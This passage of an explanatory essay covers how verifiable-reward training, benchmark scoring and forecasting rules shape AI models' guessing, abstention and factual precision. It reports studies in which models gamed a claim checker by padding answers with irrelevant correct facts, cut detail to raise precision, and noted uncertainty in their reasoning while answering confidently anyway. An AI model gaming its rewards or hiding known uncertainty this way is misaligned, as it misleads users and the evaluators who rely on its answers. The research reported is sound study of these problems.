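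With the remedy, the method beat training with a reward model alone by an average of 3.29 points on one model and 2.6 on another, across seven benchmarks that included chat, creative writing and instruction following. The average is rough because it combines scores out of ten with percentages. But both methods used the same amount of data and computing, so the result is good evidence that learning to recognize better responses can help a model write them.

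This fits with what Yin and colleagues found. A record of people's preferences contains information about what makes a letter helpful or a story moving, which the answer key to a math problem lacks. A verifier can therefore improve open-ended work if its answer key contains that kind of information. But a key built from preferences, like a reward model, rewards whatever people preferred, including anything they preferred for bad reasons.

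### Progress on hard-to-score tasks at the frontier

AI companies train their models for much longer than university researchers can, and on many more kinds of task. If training on checkable answers produces lopsided abilities, their models should show it. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has tried to measure both checkable and open-ended ability. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs to do it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest horizon was around an hour. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

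METR also included tasks whose results take judgment to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The second task is about as close as any current benchmark comes to an unresolvable question, since no later event will settle how good a philosophical argument was. This also means that models can only be judged against a standard people have set, and a model that disagreed with those people for good reasons would lose marks.

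METR's results suggest that AI is improving at work that is hard to check, as well as at checkable work. According to Newsroom America, METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago, though the bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's own staff. Kinniment and colleagues also find improvement on hard-to-score tasks. The models are weaker at these tasks than at coding, but it is unclear whether they are also improving more slowly, because nobody can convert a move from one verbal grade to another into a doubling time and compare it with 3.6 months. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the report, expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

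Even on checkable tasks, the rapid growth in AI time horizons seems fairly secure, but the exact horizons are much less so. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, examined METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people. A systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 10-hour horizon could really be 4 hours or 23. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may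 also have given its harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

None of this shows that checkable rewards caused the gap between coding and judgment. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, examines whether several measures of AI progress sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, which rely heavily on reinforcement learning. Three measures did, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. We would expect this pattern if checkable rewards were responsible, and Epoch AI warns that progress on harder-to-verify tasks may not have sped up as much. But it also notes that AI companies had specifically targeted programming and mathematics, so progress there could be due as much to money and attention as to the ease of checking.

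WeirdML V2, a benchmark on which progress did not speed up, helps a little in telling these apart. Models write programs that learn from unusual data, and the programs' accuracy determines the score, so the test is checkable. Epoch AI suggests that progress didn't accelerate because recent reinforcement learning hadn't focused on that kind of setup. If so, an ability doesn't improve faster just because it can be checked, and developers also have to train for it. The evidence is thin, however, because only about a year of the data predates reasoning models.

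OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much coding agents, AI systems that carry out programming tasks largely by themselves, speed up the company's research. Newsroom America reports that OpenAI found its models do worse on tasks that employees assign than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. People disagree about how to interpret this difference. Real assignments are often harder to check, but they can also be harder in general, and they may depend on knowledge of the company that a benchmark doesn't require.

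The agents are nevertheless improving quickly at this work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimates that in October the agents completed, without human help, 46% of assignments that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For assignments of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users. Engineers can test that code for speed and correct output, while monitoring a training run often means judging whether something looks wrong. If checkability were the main factor in what these agents do well, we would expect a higher success rate for writing the code than for monitoring.

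## Guessing, abstaining and choosing claims that are easy to support

A model can be good at open-ended work and still answer confidently when it should say it doesn't know. The usual way of marking answers encourages this by giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else. "I don't know" then earns the same as a wrong answer, while a guess might earn 1.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. If a model's best answer has probability p of being right, guessing scores p on average and abstaining scores zero, so guessing is better however small p is. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to help explain hallucinations, which are plausible false statements that a model makes with confidence. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only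 if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A random date has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so even a random guess scores better on average than admitting ignorance.

GRPO's group comparison passes this incentive on to the model. If a model makes eight attempts at a hard question, and six are "I don't know", one is a wrong guess and one is a lucky guess, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The lucky guess therefore gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4, so training makes the guess more likely and "I don't know" less likely. If no attempt is right, nothing changes. This kind of training can therefore make abstaining less likely but never more likely.

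A penalty for wrong answers changes the calculation. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess earns on average

p − (1 − p) · L

This is above zero only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). To make guessing worthwhile only above some confidence t, the trainer sets

L = t / (1 − t)

For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 60% sure would lose 0.6 points on average by guessing, one that is 75% sure would break even, and one that is 90% sure would gain 0.6. Some school exams have long used penalties of this kind. Kalai and colleagues also recommend stating the penalty in the question itself, so that the same model can guess freely when the penalty is small and hold back when it is large.

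Most tests of AI models have no such penalty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark answers from 1 to 10, and its instructions suggest that admitting ignorance could score lower than a fair answer containing false statements. Developers use such benchmarks to choose between models, so the incentive to guess remains even if no one trains on the benchmarks directly.

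OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives results for two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last three columns below show those results under different penalties, in points per 100 questions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | No penalty | Penalty 1 | Penalty 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
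| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

The older o4-mini scores higher under ordinary marking despite making almost three times as many mistakes. With a penalty of 3, a model that never answered anything would outscore both. That comparison is a little unfair because the models hadn't been told about a penalty. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) told four leading models of late 2025 how the test would score them. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough, and all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

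The same study tested a remedy in which a model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, this reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated the penalty for wrong answers, the remedy raised every model's score.

This scoring scheme still requires an answer key. A trainer can deduct 3 points for a wrong birthday but not for a wrong estimate of the stimulus's effect, because nobody can establish that the estimate was wrong. The scheme also doesn't accommodate a range like the CBO's, which is neither a single answer nor an abstention. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the categories right, wrong and "I don't know" are incomplete. For questions without a key, a trainer could decide in advance that abstaining is correct, and several experiments have tried this.

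### Questions that have no answer

Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested whether ordinary RLVR makes models answer unanswerable questions. They started with about 40,000 competition math problems and had OpenAI's o3-mini make some of them unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary condition or replacing a specific set of numbers with "some positive integers". They told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. They then trained four small models on the original, solvable problems and measured how often each one refused unanswerable questions before and after this training.

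All four models refused less often after training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, refused 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% after. Across the four models and three tests, the refusal rate after training was 1% or less in eight of the twelve cases.

In a second experiment, unanswerable problems replaced 10% of the training set, and "I don't know" earned the reward on those problems only. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems. It also refused 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, although it had trained only on math. The training also lowered its accuracy from 90% to 85% on grade-school math and from 57% to 50% on harder competition problems. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, barely changed until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training set.

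The loss of abstention in this experiment therefore seems to come largely from what the training set left out. But the 99% figure may overstate the remedy's success, because all the solvable questions in the study were mathematical, and the results don't show whether the model had also begun refusing factual questions it could answer. The remedy also works by making "this has no answer" a checkable claim, which a program can compare with a label. Labeling is easy for a math problem with a missing number but harder for the stimulus question, because economists disagree about whether that question can be answered at all.

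Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on a much wider range of questions. They combined 20 datasets, with over 35,000 unanswerable questions, and sorted them into six types:

- Nobody knows the answer.
- The context lacks a necessary detail, as when someone asks how much of a drug to give a dog, at 5 mg per kilogram, without giving its weight.
- It is unclear what the person wants to know.
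- The answer depends on personal views or experience.
- The question assumes something false.
- The answer may have changed since the model's training.

A language model judged whether each response abstained, and its judgments agreed with human labels 88% of the time. A response could count as abstaining even if it only expressed uncertainty or answered part of the question.

The models generally did well only on questions whose answers nobody knows, and on one dataset of this type they were close to perfect. They struggled with the other five types, and on a medical dataset they almost never abstained when they should have. Even the best model overall had persistent trouble with missing details, subjective questions and false assumptions. Larger models were barely better than smaller ones in the same family.

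This is mildly reassuring about some unresolvable questions, since a model trained on many discussions of a famous mystery has probably also been trained on statements that it is unsolved. It is less reassuring about questions of value, where a model may, for example, give a definite answer about whether the stimulus was worth its cost without mentioning that the answer depends on how one weighs jobs against debt.

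Kirichenko and colleagues also tested the *Tulu 3* model after each stage of its training. The first two stages, which used written examples and then pairs of answers with one marked as better, improved abstention on most types of question. However, abstention on questions with missing context dropped sharply in the first stage. The last stage, RLVR, made abstention worse. This comparison is useful because it follows one model throughout training and isolates the stage with verifiable rewards.

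The study's best-known result is that two models tuned for long reasoning abstained 24% less on average than the models they started from, even on math and science. This evidence is less direct, because both models learned to reason by imitating solutions that other models wrote. Verifiable rewards could have affected them only through those solutions.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, which compared reasoning models from six families with ordinary versions of the same models. The ordinary versions were better at abstaining than at answering, and the reverse was true of the reasoning versions. In an experiment, 83 people recognized unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models did. But the people had an easier task, because they chose between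 two buttons, one of which said "Not definitively answerable", while the models, which were warned that information might be missing, had to write free responses.

The models often seem to detect the problem and answer anyway. Kirichenko and colleagues found expressions of uncertainty in the models' written reasoning that were missing from the final answers, and letting one model reason for longer raised its accuracy but did not improve its abstention. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but fail to act on the distinction. Tsvilodub and colleagues found that models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify the missing information. We would expect this if training had taught models to finish with an answer regardless of what their reasoning had found.

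If so, changing the reward should help, and two studies found that it does. Tsvilodub and colleagues penalized models for continuing to reason after they had worked out whether a question was missing information. Small models trained this way abstained correctly 14.7% more often on average and wrote 44% less reasoning, while still answering solvable questions about as well. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave partial credit for "I don't know" and found that a moderate amount reduced wrong answers without badly hurting performance, particularly in larger models.

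Other researchers have trained models with a fixed penalty for errors. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that each penalty produces a model suited to only one level of caution. The TruthRL method, for example, uses a penalty of 1, which teaches a model to answer when it is more than 50% sure. That threshold is too low for medicine and perhaps too high for a casual quiz. One alternative is to state the desired confidence in the prompt. Another is to reward the model for stating its own confidence accurately. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives such a reward by averaging the penalty over all thresholds.

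### Higher scores from more attempts

A model that stops abstaining can appear more capable than it is. Suppose a model attempts 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 150 right. After training, it attempts all 1,000, still gets 150 of the original 600 right, and gets 40 of the other 400 right. Its accuracy across all 1,000 questions has risen from 15% to 19%, but the number of wrong answers has also risen, from 450 to 810.

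Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, looked for this effect on factual questions. They counted the questions each model left unanswered, then compared accuracy only on questions that all models of the same size had attempted.

| Model | Questions not attempted | Accuracy on shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 1,136 | 12.5% |
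| 14B, imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 102 | 10.5% |
| 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 2,492 | 17.4% |
| 32B, imitating DeepSeek-R1 | 76 | 17.5% |
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 480 | 27.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81 | 34.6% |

Both sizes of Qwen nearly stopped abstaining, while their accuracy on the shared questions stayed flat or fell. The models that only imitated R1's solutions abstained about as rarely as those trained with reinforcement learning, so a model can learn to always answer by imitating another model's solutions, even without being rewarded directly.

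DeepSeek-R1 attempted more questions than V3 and was also more accurate on the questions both attempted. Its stated confidence was closer to its actual accuracy, with an average gap of 0.32 compared with 0.50 for V3. In the 14B models, however, that gap grew. Tu and colleagues conclude that more reinforcement learning encourages attempts, and that whether this improves the answers overall depends on how well the model can judge its own confidence.

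Tu and colleagues give two further reasons to think that some reported gains from RLVR are too large. The first is that researchers sometimes let the trained model make more attempts than the original, or use different settings. To measure the effect of such choices, they re-ran seven models under a common procedure, averaging 32 attempts at each problem. Of the 14 scores they re-ran, eight came out lower than reported and six came out higher. The average drop was about 2 points, and half of that came from a small model called Open-RS3, which had the biggest drop, from a reported 46.7% to 30.9% on the 2024 AIME. Since changing the random seed and settings can move an AIME score by 3 to 5 points, this is good evidence that individual results are unreliable, but weaker evidence that reported gains are generally exaggerated.

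The other reason is that the test problems may have been in the models' training data. Tu and colleagues gave models the first 80% of each problem and had them complete the rest and answer it. Qwen2.5-Math-7B got 58% of the answers right on MATH-500, an older collection, and none on AIME 2025, which was released after the model was trained. The AIME is also much harder, so memorization doesn't explain the whole difference, but a model that can answer a problem without seeing the end of it was probably trained on that problem. The larger Qwen3-14B-Base showed the same pattern. Yin and colleagues used MATH-500 and a smaller Qwen3 model to compare math and chat training, so some of the mathematical improvement they measured could be better recall.

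Tu and colleagues still consider RLVR valuable and ready for use in industry, but they want researchers to report abstentions and calibration (how well stated confidence matches accuracy) with every accuracy score.

### How a program scores a long answer

A report or a biography contains many statements, and some can be right while others are wrong. FActScore, a method from 2023, deals with this by using a language model to check each statement against Wikipedia. SAFE and VeriScore followed in 2024 and search the web instead. The methods share most of their steps, which *FactCorrector* (2026) also describes for a newer one:

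1. A language model splits the answer into short claims, each stating one fact.
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense by itself. "It cost $830 billion" becomes "The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act cost $830 billion."
3. A search finds documents that bear on the claim.
4. A language model decides whether the documents support the claim.
5. The program divides the number of supported claims by the total. The result is the answer's *precision*.

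FActScore and SAFE treat every claim as checkable. VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims in its first step, so it discards things like opinions and advice.

Suppose someone asks whether the 2009 stimulus was worth its cost, and a model replies:

> (1) Congress passed the American Recovery and Reinvestment Act in February 2009. (2) It cost about $830 billion. (3) The CBO estimated that it lowered unemployment at the end of 2010 by 0.3 to 1.9 percentage points. (4) Without it, unemployment would have passed 12%. (5) The extra debt was probably worth it, though less clearly so if the true effect was near the bottom of the CBO's range.

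A search supports the first three sentences but not the fourth. The fifth is a sensible judgment. The answer's precision depends on which sentences the model includes and how the program treats the judgment.

| Sentences included | Precision if the program discards the judgment | Precision if it counts the judgment as unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/3 = 1.00 |
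| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| All five | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

When a model is rewarded for precision, a single safe sentence scores as well as three informative ones. Every further claim carries some risk of being wrong, so the model does best by saying little. The fourth sentence is rightly penalized, but the fifth, the only one that answers the question, adds nothing to the score under one method and lowers it by a quarter under the other.

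A model could recover some credit by reporting other people's judgments, because a claim like "Forty-six percent of a panel of economists agreed that the benefits would exceed the costs" can be checked. These reports often help readers, but a model that learned to give only them would no longer weigh the evidence itself.

### What happens when models train on these scores

Training on math and code seems to make long factual answers less reliable, which is one reason for rewarding supported claims directly. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had an average precision of 44.7% on six tests of long answers, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3. Another reasoning model, QwQ-32B, scored 38.3%, compared with 51.4% for its non-reasoning counterpart. They suspect this is because reinforcement learning had concentrated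 on logical tasks and neglected facts.

They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model, to write more accurate long answers. VeriScore took about two minutes to check one answer, too long for training that needs thousands of them, so they built a version that took under five seconds. Their full reward for an answer with T checkable claims, of which F are supported, is

F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · R

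The first term is close to precision, and the second rewards detail. R is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. Chen and colleagues tried several combinations of weights, each after first training the model to imitate accurate examples. The win rate below is how often a separate judge, GPT-4o, chose the trained model's answers over the original model's.

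| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, λ = 0.01 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, λ = 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

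Rewarding precision alone made the answers less relevant but, in this table, no less detailed. Chen and colleagues warn, however, that models can learn to shorten their answers, and the imitation stage by itself had cut the number of supported claims by a quarter. The "+ 1" in the formula may have helped keep the answers detailed. One correct claim scores 1/2 and three score 3/4, so a model can raise its score by adding claims that are very likely to be correct.

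Adding a reward for detail made answers less relevant. In an early experiment, when asked who Leon Wildes is, a model replied that he is an immigration attorney, said it had few details about him, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The claim checker flagged none of them. The relevance term corrected this. With it, the judge preferred the new answers to the original model's, and precision was still 23 points higher. When the weight on detail was large enough, the model padded its answers again.

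The relevance term is also the only part of this reward that can favor a sound judgment, because the judge reads the whole answer. But with μ at 0.1, winning the comparison adds no more reward than raising the first term from 0.6 to 0.7. Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether their model made fewer judgments after training, and their test questions mostly asked for facts. They also used VeriScore for both training and the final test, and had no people check the results, so some of the gain may reflect VeriScore's quirks.

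*Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that models commonly learned to avoid errors by giving answers that were too brief or uninformative. One attempted correction rewarded an answer when a judge, told to ignore accuracy, found it more informative than the original model's. Its weakness was apparently that the original answers contained so many false statements that the judge kept preferring the shorter ones. Another correction penalized answers that were less detailed than the original. The experiments showed a tradeoff between the number of claims and their accuracy, and the right balance depends on what the answers are for.

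Rubric rewards have the opposite problem. A typical rubric reward adds up the criteria that an answer meets, weighted by importance, so a model can score well by writing at length to cover everything. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) corrects this by also measuring what fraction of the answer's content is both necessary and factually correct, and rewarding a weighted harmonic mean of the two scores. With equal weights, an answer that meets 90% of the criteria but whose content is only 30% necessary and correct gets 0.45, while an answer that scores 80% on both gets 0.8.

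A rubric can also include a criterion such as "weighs the added debt against the jobs saved", under which the fifth sentence about the stimulus can receive credit. Whether that sentence would also count as useful content depends on how the grader treats statements that no fact can confirm.

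## Scoring rules, unresolved questions and the choice of what to forecast

When a test penalizes wrong answers, a model's decision to answer shows only that its confidence is above some threshold. A probability gives more information, since a model might answer at either 70% or 95% confidence. In the 1950s, meteorologists worked out how to score probabilities so that forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. But these scores work only for questions whose answers become known, and they give forecasters no particular reason to answer the important ones.

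### Why honesty earns the best expected score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the best-known score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores (1 − 0.7)², or 0.09, if the event happens, and 0.7², or 0.49, if it doesn't. (Brier's original version adds the squared errors for "yes" and "no", which doubles every score, and some platforms still use it.)

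Consider a forecaster who believes that an event has a 70% chance but is free to report any probability q. The expected score is

0.7·(1 − q)² + 0.3·q²

which multiplies out to

0.21 + (q − 0.7)²

The squared term is zero when q is 0.7 and positive otherwise, so an honest report has the lowest expected score, 0.21. Reporting 50% or 90% would raise it to 0.25, and reporting 100% would raise it to 0.30. For any belief p, the expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², so honesty is best whatever the forecaster believes. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, call a scoring rule strictly proper if the honest report has a better expected score than every other report, as it does here.

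Some natural-looking scores fail this test. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, a guide to scoring on a large public forecasting platform, discusses a score equal to the probability a forecaster assigned to what happened. Someone predicting whether a fair die will land on six should say about 17%, but that forecast would score 0.72 on average, while a forecast of 5% would score 0.80.

The other common proper rule is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better, and a perfect score is 0. With a belief of 70%, the expected score is

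0.7·ln(q) + 0.3·ln(1 − q)

This is highest where its slope, 0.7/q − 0.3/(1 − q), is zero, which is again at q = 0.7. The logarithmic score penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. A forecaster who moves from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if they are right and loses 2.3 if they are wrong, whereas under the Brier score they lose only 0.02 if they are wrong. In a note on its 2023 redesign, Metaculus gives this sensitivity to unlikely events as a reason for using logarithmic scores.

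*Elicitation of Personal Probabilities and Expectations* (Leonard Savage, 1971) and *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery, 2007) developed the general theory. Any curve that bends upward over the probabilities from 0 to 1 gives a proper rule, so there are infinitely many. When the forecaster reports q, the sponsor draws the straight line that touches the curve at q. The score is the line's height at 1 if the event happens and at 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes the probability is p therefore expects a score equal to the line's height at p. Because the curve bends upward, each line lies below it except where they touch, so reporting p gives the highest expected score. The curve q² − q produces the Brier score with its sign reversed.

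This guarantee covers only honesty about a question that the forecaster has decided to answer and that someone will score. It doesn't cover which questions forecasters choose or how hard they work on them. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, describes a dispute about this on Metaculus. Everyone agreed that the points system was proper. But on many questions forecasters gained points even if they were as wrong as possible, so a person who spent one second on each of a thousand questions would beat someone who spent an hour researching one. Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, replied that the platform becomes more useful as people make more predictions. The best strategy for someone who didn't want to think was to repeat the crowd's forecast, which was also fairly harmless. Metaculus replaced these points in late 2023.

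### When a question may never resolve

If a sponsor pays $100 minus 100 times the Brier score, a forecaster who knows nothing reports 50% and earns $75. An afternoon of research would move their belief to either 80% or 20%, which gives an expected Brier score of 0.16 and a payment of $84. The research is worth the $9 difference.

Now suppose the question resolves with probability r, whatever the answer turns out to be, and the sponsor pays nothing if it doesn't resolve. Honest reporting still maximizes the forecaster's expected payment, because every expected payment is multiplied by the same positive number, r. But the research is now worth only $9·r. If r is 0.2, it is worth $1.80, and a forecaster who wants at least $5 for an afternoon of research will skip it and report 50%, which is honest but uninformative. Delay also weakens the reward, even when resolution is certain. If the question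 can't resolve at all, forecasters have no financial reason even to be honest.

A different problem arises when the chance of resolution depends on the answer. Take an art expert who has to give the probability that a painting is a forgery. A laboratory that finds a modern pigment in a supposedly old painting has settled the question, but finding only old pigments doesn't prove that the painting is genuine. Let r1 be the probability that the question resolves if the painting is forged, and r0 the probability that it resolves if the painting is genuine. An expert who believes p and reports q then has an expected penalty of

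p·r1·(1 − q)² + (1 − p)·r0·q²

which is smallest at

q = p·r1 / (p·r1 + (1 − p)·r0)

With p = 0.5, r1 = 0.9 and r0 = 0.3, the best report is 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. An expert who thinks there is a 50% chance of a forgery should therefore report 75%.

In a hypothetical set of 100 such paintings, 50 are forgeries. The laboratory identifies 45 of the forgeries and confirms 15 of the genuine paintings, so 75% of the 60 cases that resolve are forgeries. The scoring rule still rewards an honest probability, but it is the probability of a forgery *given that the question resolves*. If r1 and r0 are equal, this is the same as the overall probability of a forgery.

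Checking the experts' track records won't reveal the problem, because on the resolved cases an expert who always said 75% looks perfectly calibrated, while one who honestly said 50% looks underconfident. Training an AI model with Brier scores on the resolved cases would likewise teach it to answer 75%. The distortion multiplies the odds by r1/r0, which is 3 here, so someone who knew r1 and r0 could correct for it. But people rarely know how often cases would be resolved under each answer.

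Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, found a version of this problem in the rules of Good Judgment Open, a public site run by the forecasting company Good Judgment. The site averaged a forecaster's Brier scores over the time a question was open. In their example, an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves as "no" after a year. If the event happens, the forecast for those two weeks determines the whole score. If it doesn't, the same forecast counts for only 2/52 of the score. These weights act like r1 = 1 and r0 = 2/52, so the best report for someone who believes 10% is

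0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 2/52) ≈ 0.74

Many questions can resolve early only as "yes", such as whether a leader will leave office by some date. On a question about Thailand's prime minister, the site's consensus started out too high, as one would expect from the formula. Sempere and Lawsen don't think the forecasters started high deliberately. People who happen to start high will get better scores, and others may learn from them. Good Judgment told Sempere and Lawsen that it already knew about the flaw. It said it had pointed the flaw out during the US government tournament where it developed its methods, but other participants had voted against fixing it. Its professional forecasters use a platform with a proper scoring rule.

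The solution is to decide in advance how much each day counts. If a Metaculus question resolves early, the remaining days until its scheduled close enter the average with a score of 0. Users find this confusing, and the guide has an entry on why a correct forecast can get a small score. Metaculus' *Medals FAQ* describes a similar precaution for leaderboards. Suppose ten five-year questions each have an even chance of resolving as "yes" this week and will otherwise resolve as "no" after five years. By next week, about five will probably have resolved, all as "yes", and someone who said 99% on all ten will seem to have been right every time. Metaculus therefore keeps early resolutions on the five-year leaderboard, where the questions that resolve as "no" will eventually count against that forecaster.

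### Which questions forecasters answer

A forecaster who knows an event's exact probability, p, and reports it honestly has an expected Brier score of p(1 − p), which is worse for some questions than for others. The expected score is 0.25 for a fair coin flip and about 0.05 for an event with a 95% chance.

Sempere and Lawsen show that a forecaster who wants a low average score, and whose average is currently 0.16 (0.2 × 0.8), should skip every question whose probability lies between 20% and 80%, because answering any of them would be expected to raise the average. A forecast between 40% and 60% would raise it whatever happened, because even the better outcome scores more than 0.4², or 0.16. The skipped questions are often the ones on which a decision-maker most needs help.

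Skipping a question can also be sensible. INFER, a forecasting platform whose successor at RAND has since closed, told forecasters in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that they could skip questions on which they couldn't make an informed judgment. But an average Brier score also rewards a well-informed forecaster for skipping a question that is inherently uncertain.

One remedy is to compare forecasters with others who answered the same question, since a hard question worsens everyone's score by about the same amount. This works less well if the platform averages the differences in score. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 5% chance and a forecaster knows that it won't happen. Reporting 0% improves on the crowd's Brier score by only 0.0025. Sempere and Lawsen observe that good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by at least 0.05, so answering would pull their average down. But if the event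 is a nuclear war, policymakers would very much want to know that its probability is 0% rather than 5%.

A platform can avoid this by adding up the differences instead of averaging them. Then any improvement on the crowd helps, but so does copying it. Say two forecasters give an event probabilities of 20% and 60%. If it happens, their Brier scores are 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while someone who reports the midpoint of 40% scores 0.36. If it doesn't happen, they average 0.20 and the copier scores 0.16. The copier beats the average by 0.04 either way, without knowing anything about the question. In general, the average forecast never scores worse than the forecasters do on average, and it scores better whenever they disagree. Sempere and Lawsen warn that copying makes the crowd slower to respond to news, since people who copy forecasts on many questions seldom return to update them.

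Platforms could also require everyone to answer every question, or treat a skipped question as if the forecaster had entered the crowd's median. Under the second rule, forecasters gain nothing by copying the median, since skipping the question earns the same score, but they also get no credit for being the first to make a good forecast. Another approach is to adjust scores for question difficulty. ForecastBench, which compares AI models with people, does this because its human experts answered a fixed set of questions in 2024 and the models answer newer ones. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* calls the adjustment a serious attempt to solve the problem, but notes that the comparison remains partly an extrapolation.

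Metaculus uses several scoring rules in 2026. Its Baseline score compares a forecast with an even guess. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times (1 + log₂ of the probability given to the actual outcome), so a forecast of 50% always scores 0. The table shows the score an honest forecaster can expect.

| Belief | Expected Brier score (lower is better) | Expected Baseline score (higher is better) |
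|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 3 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 28 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 71 |

One Metaculus leaderboard ranks forecasters by the sum of their Baseline scores. An honest forecaster never expects a score below 0, so they have no reason to avoid uncertain questions. But a person with time for only a few questions will score far more on those that are nearly settled. The leaderboard also rewards answering more questions, as Metaculus intends.

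Metaculus's Peer score is the average difference between a forecaster's logarithmic score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. When Metaculus tried ranking people by their average Peer score, the winners had answered fewer than five questions and been very lucky. When it required at least 30 questions, all the winners had answered between 30 and 40. It settled on adding imaginary questions with a score of 0 to people's records until they reach a minimum, which is now equivalent to 30 questions forecast for their full duration. This makes luck less important, but someone well above the minimum with an average of +20 can still expect to lower that average by answering a question on which they expect +5. Metaculus acknowledged in 2023 that its averages could discourage strategic users from taking part.

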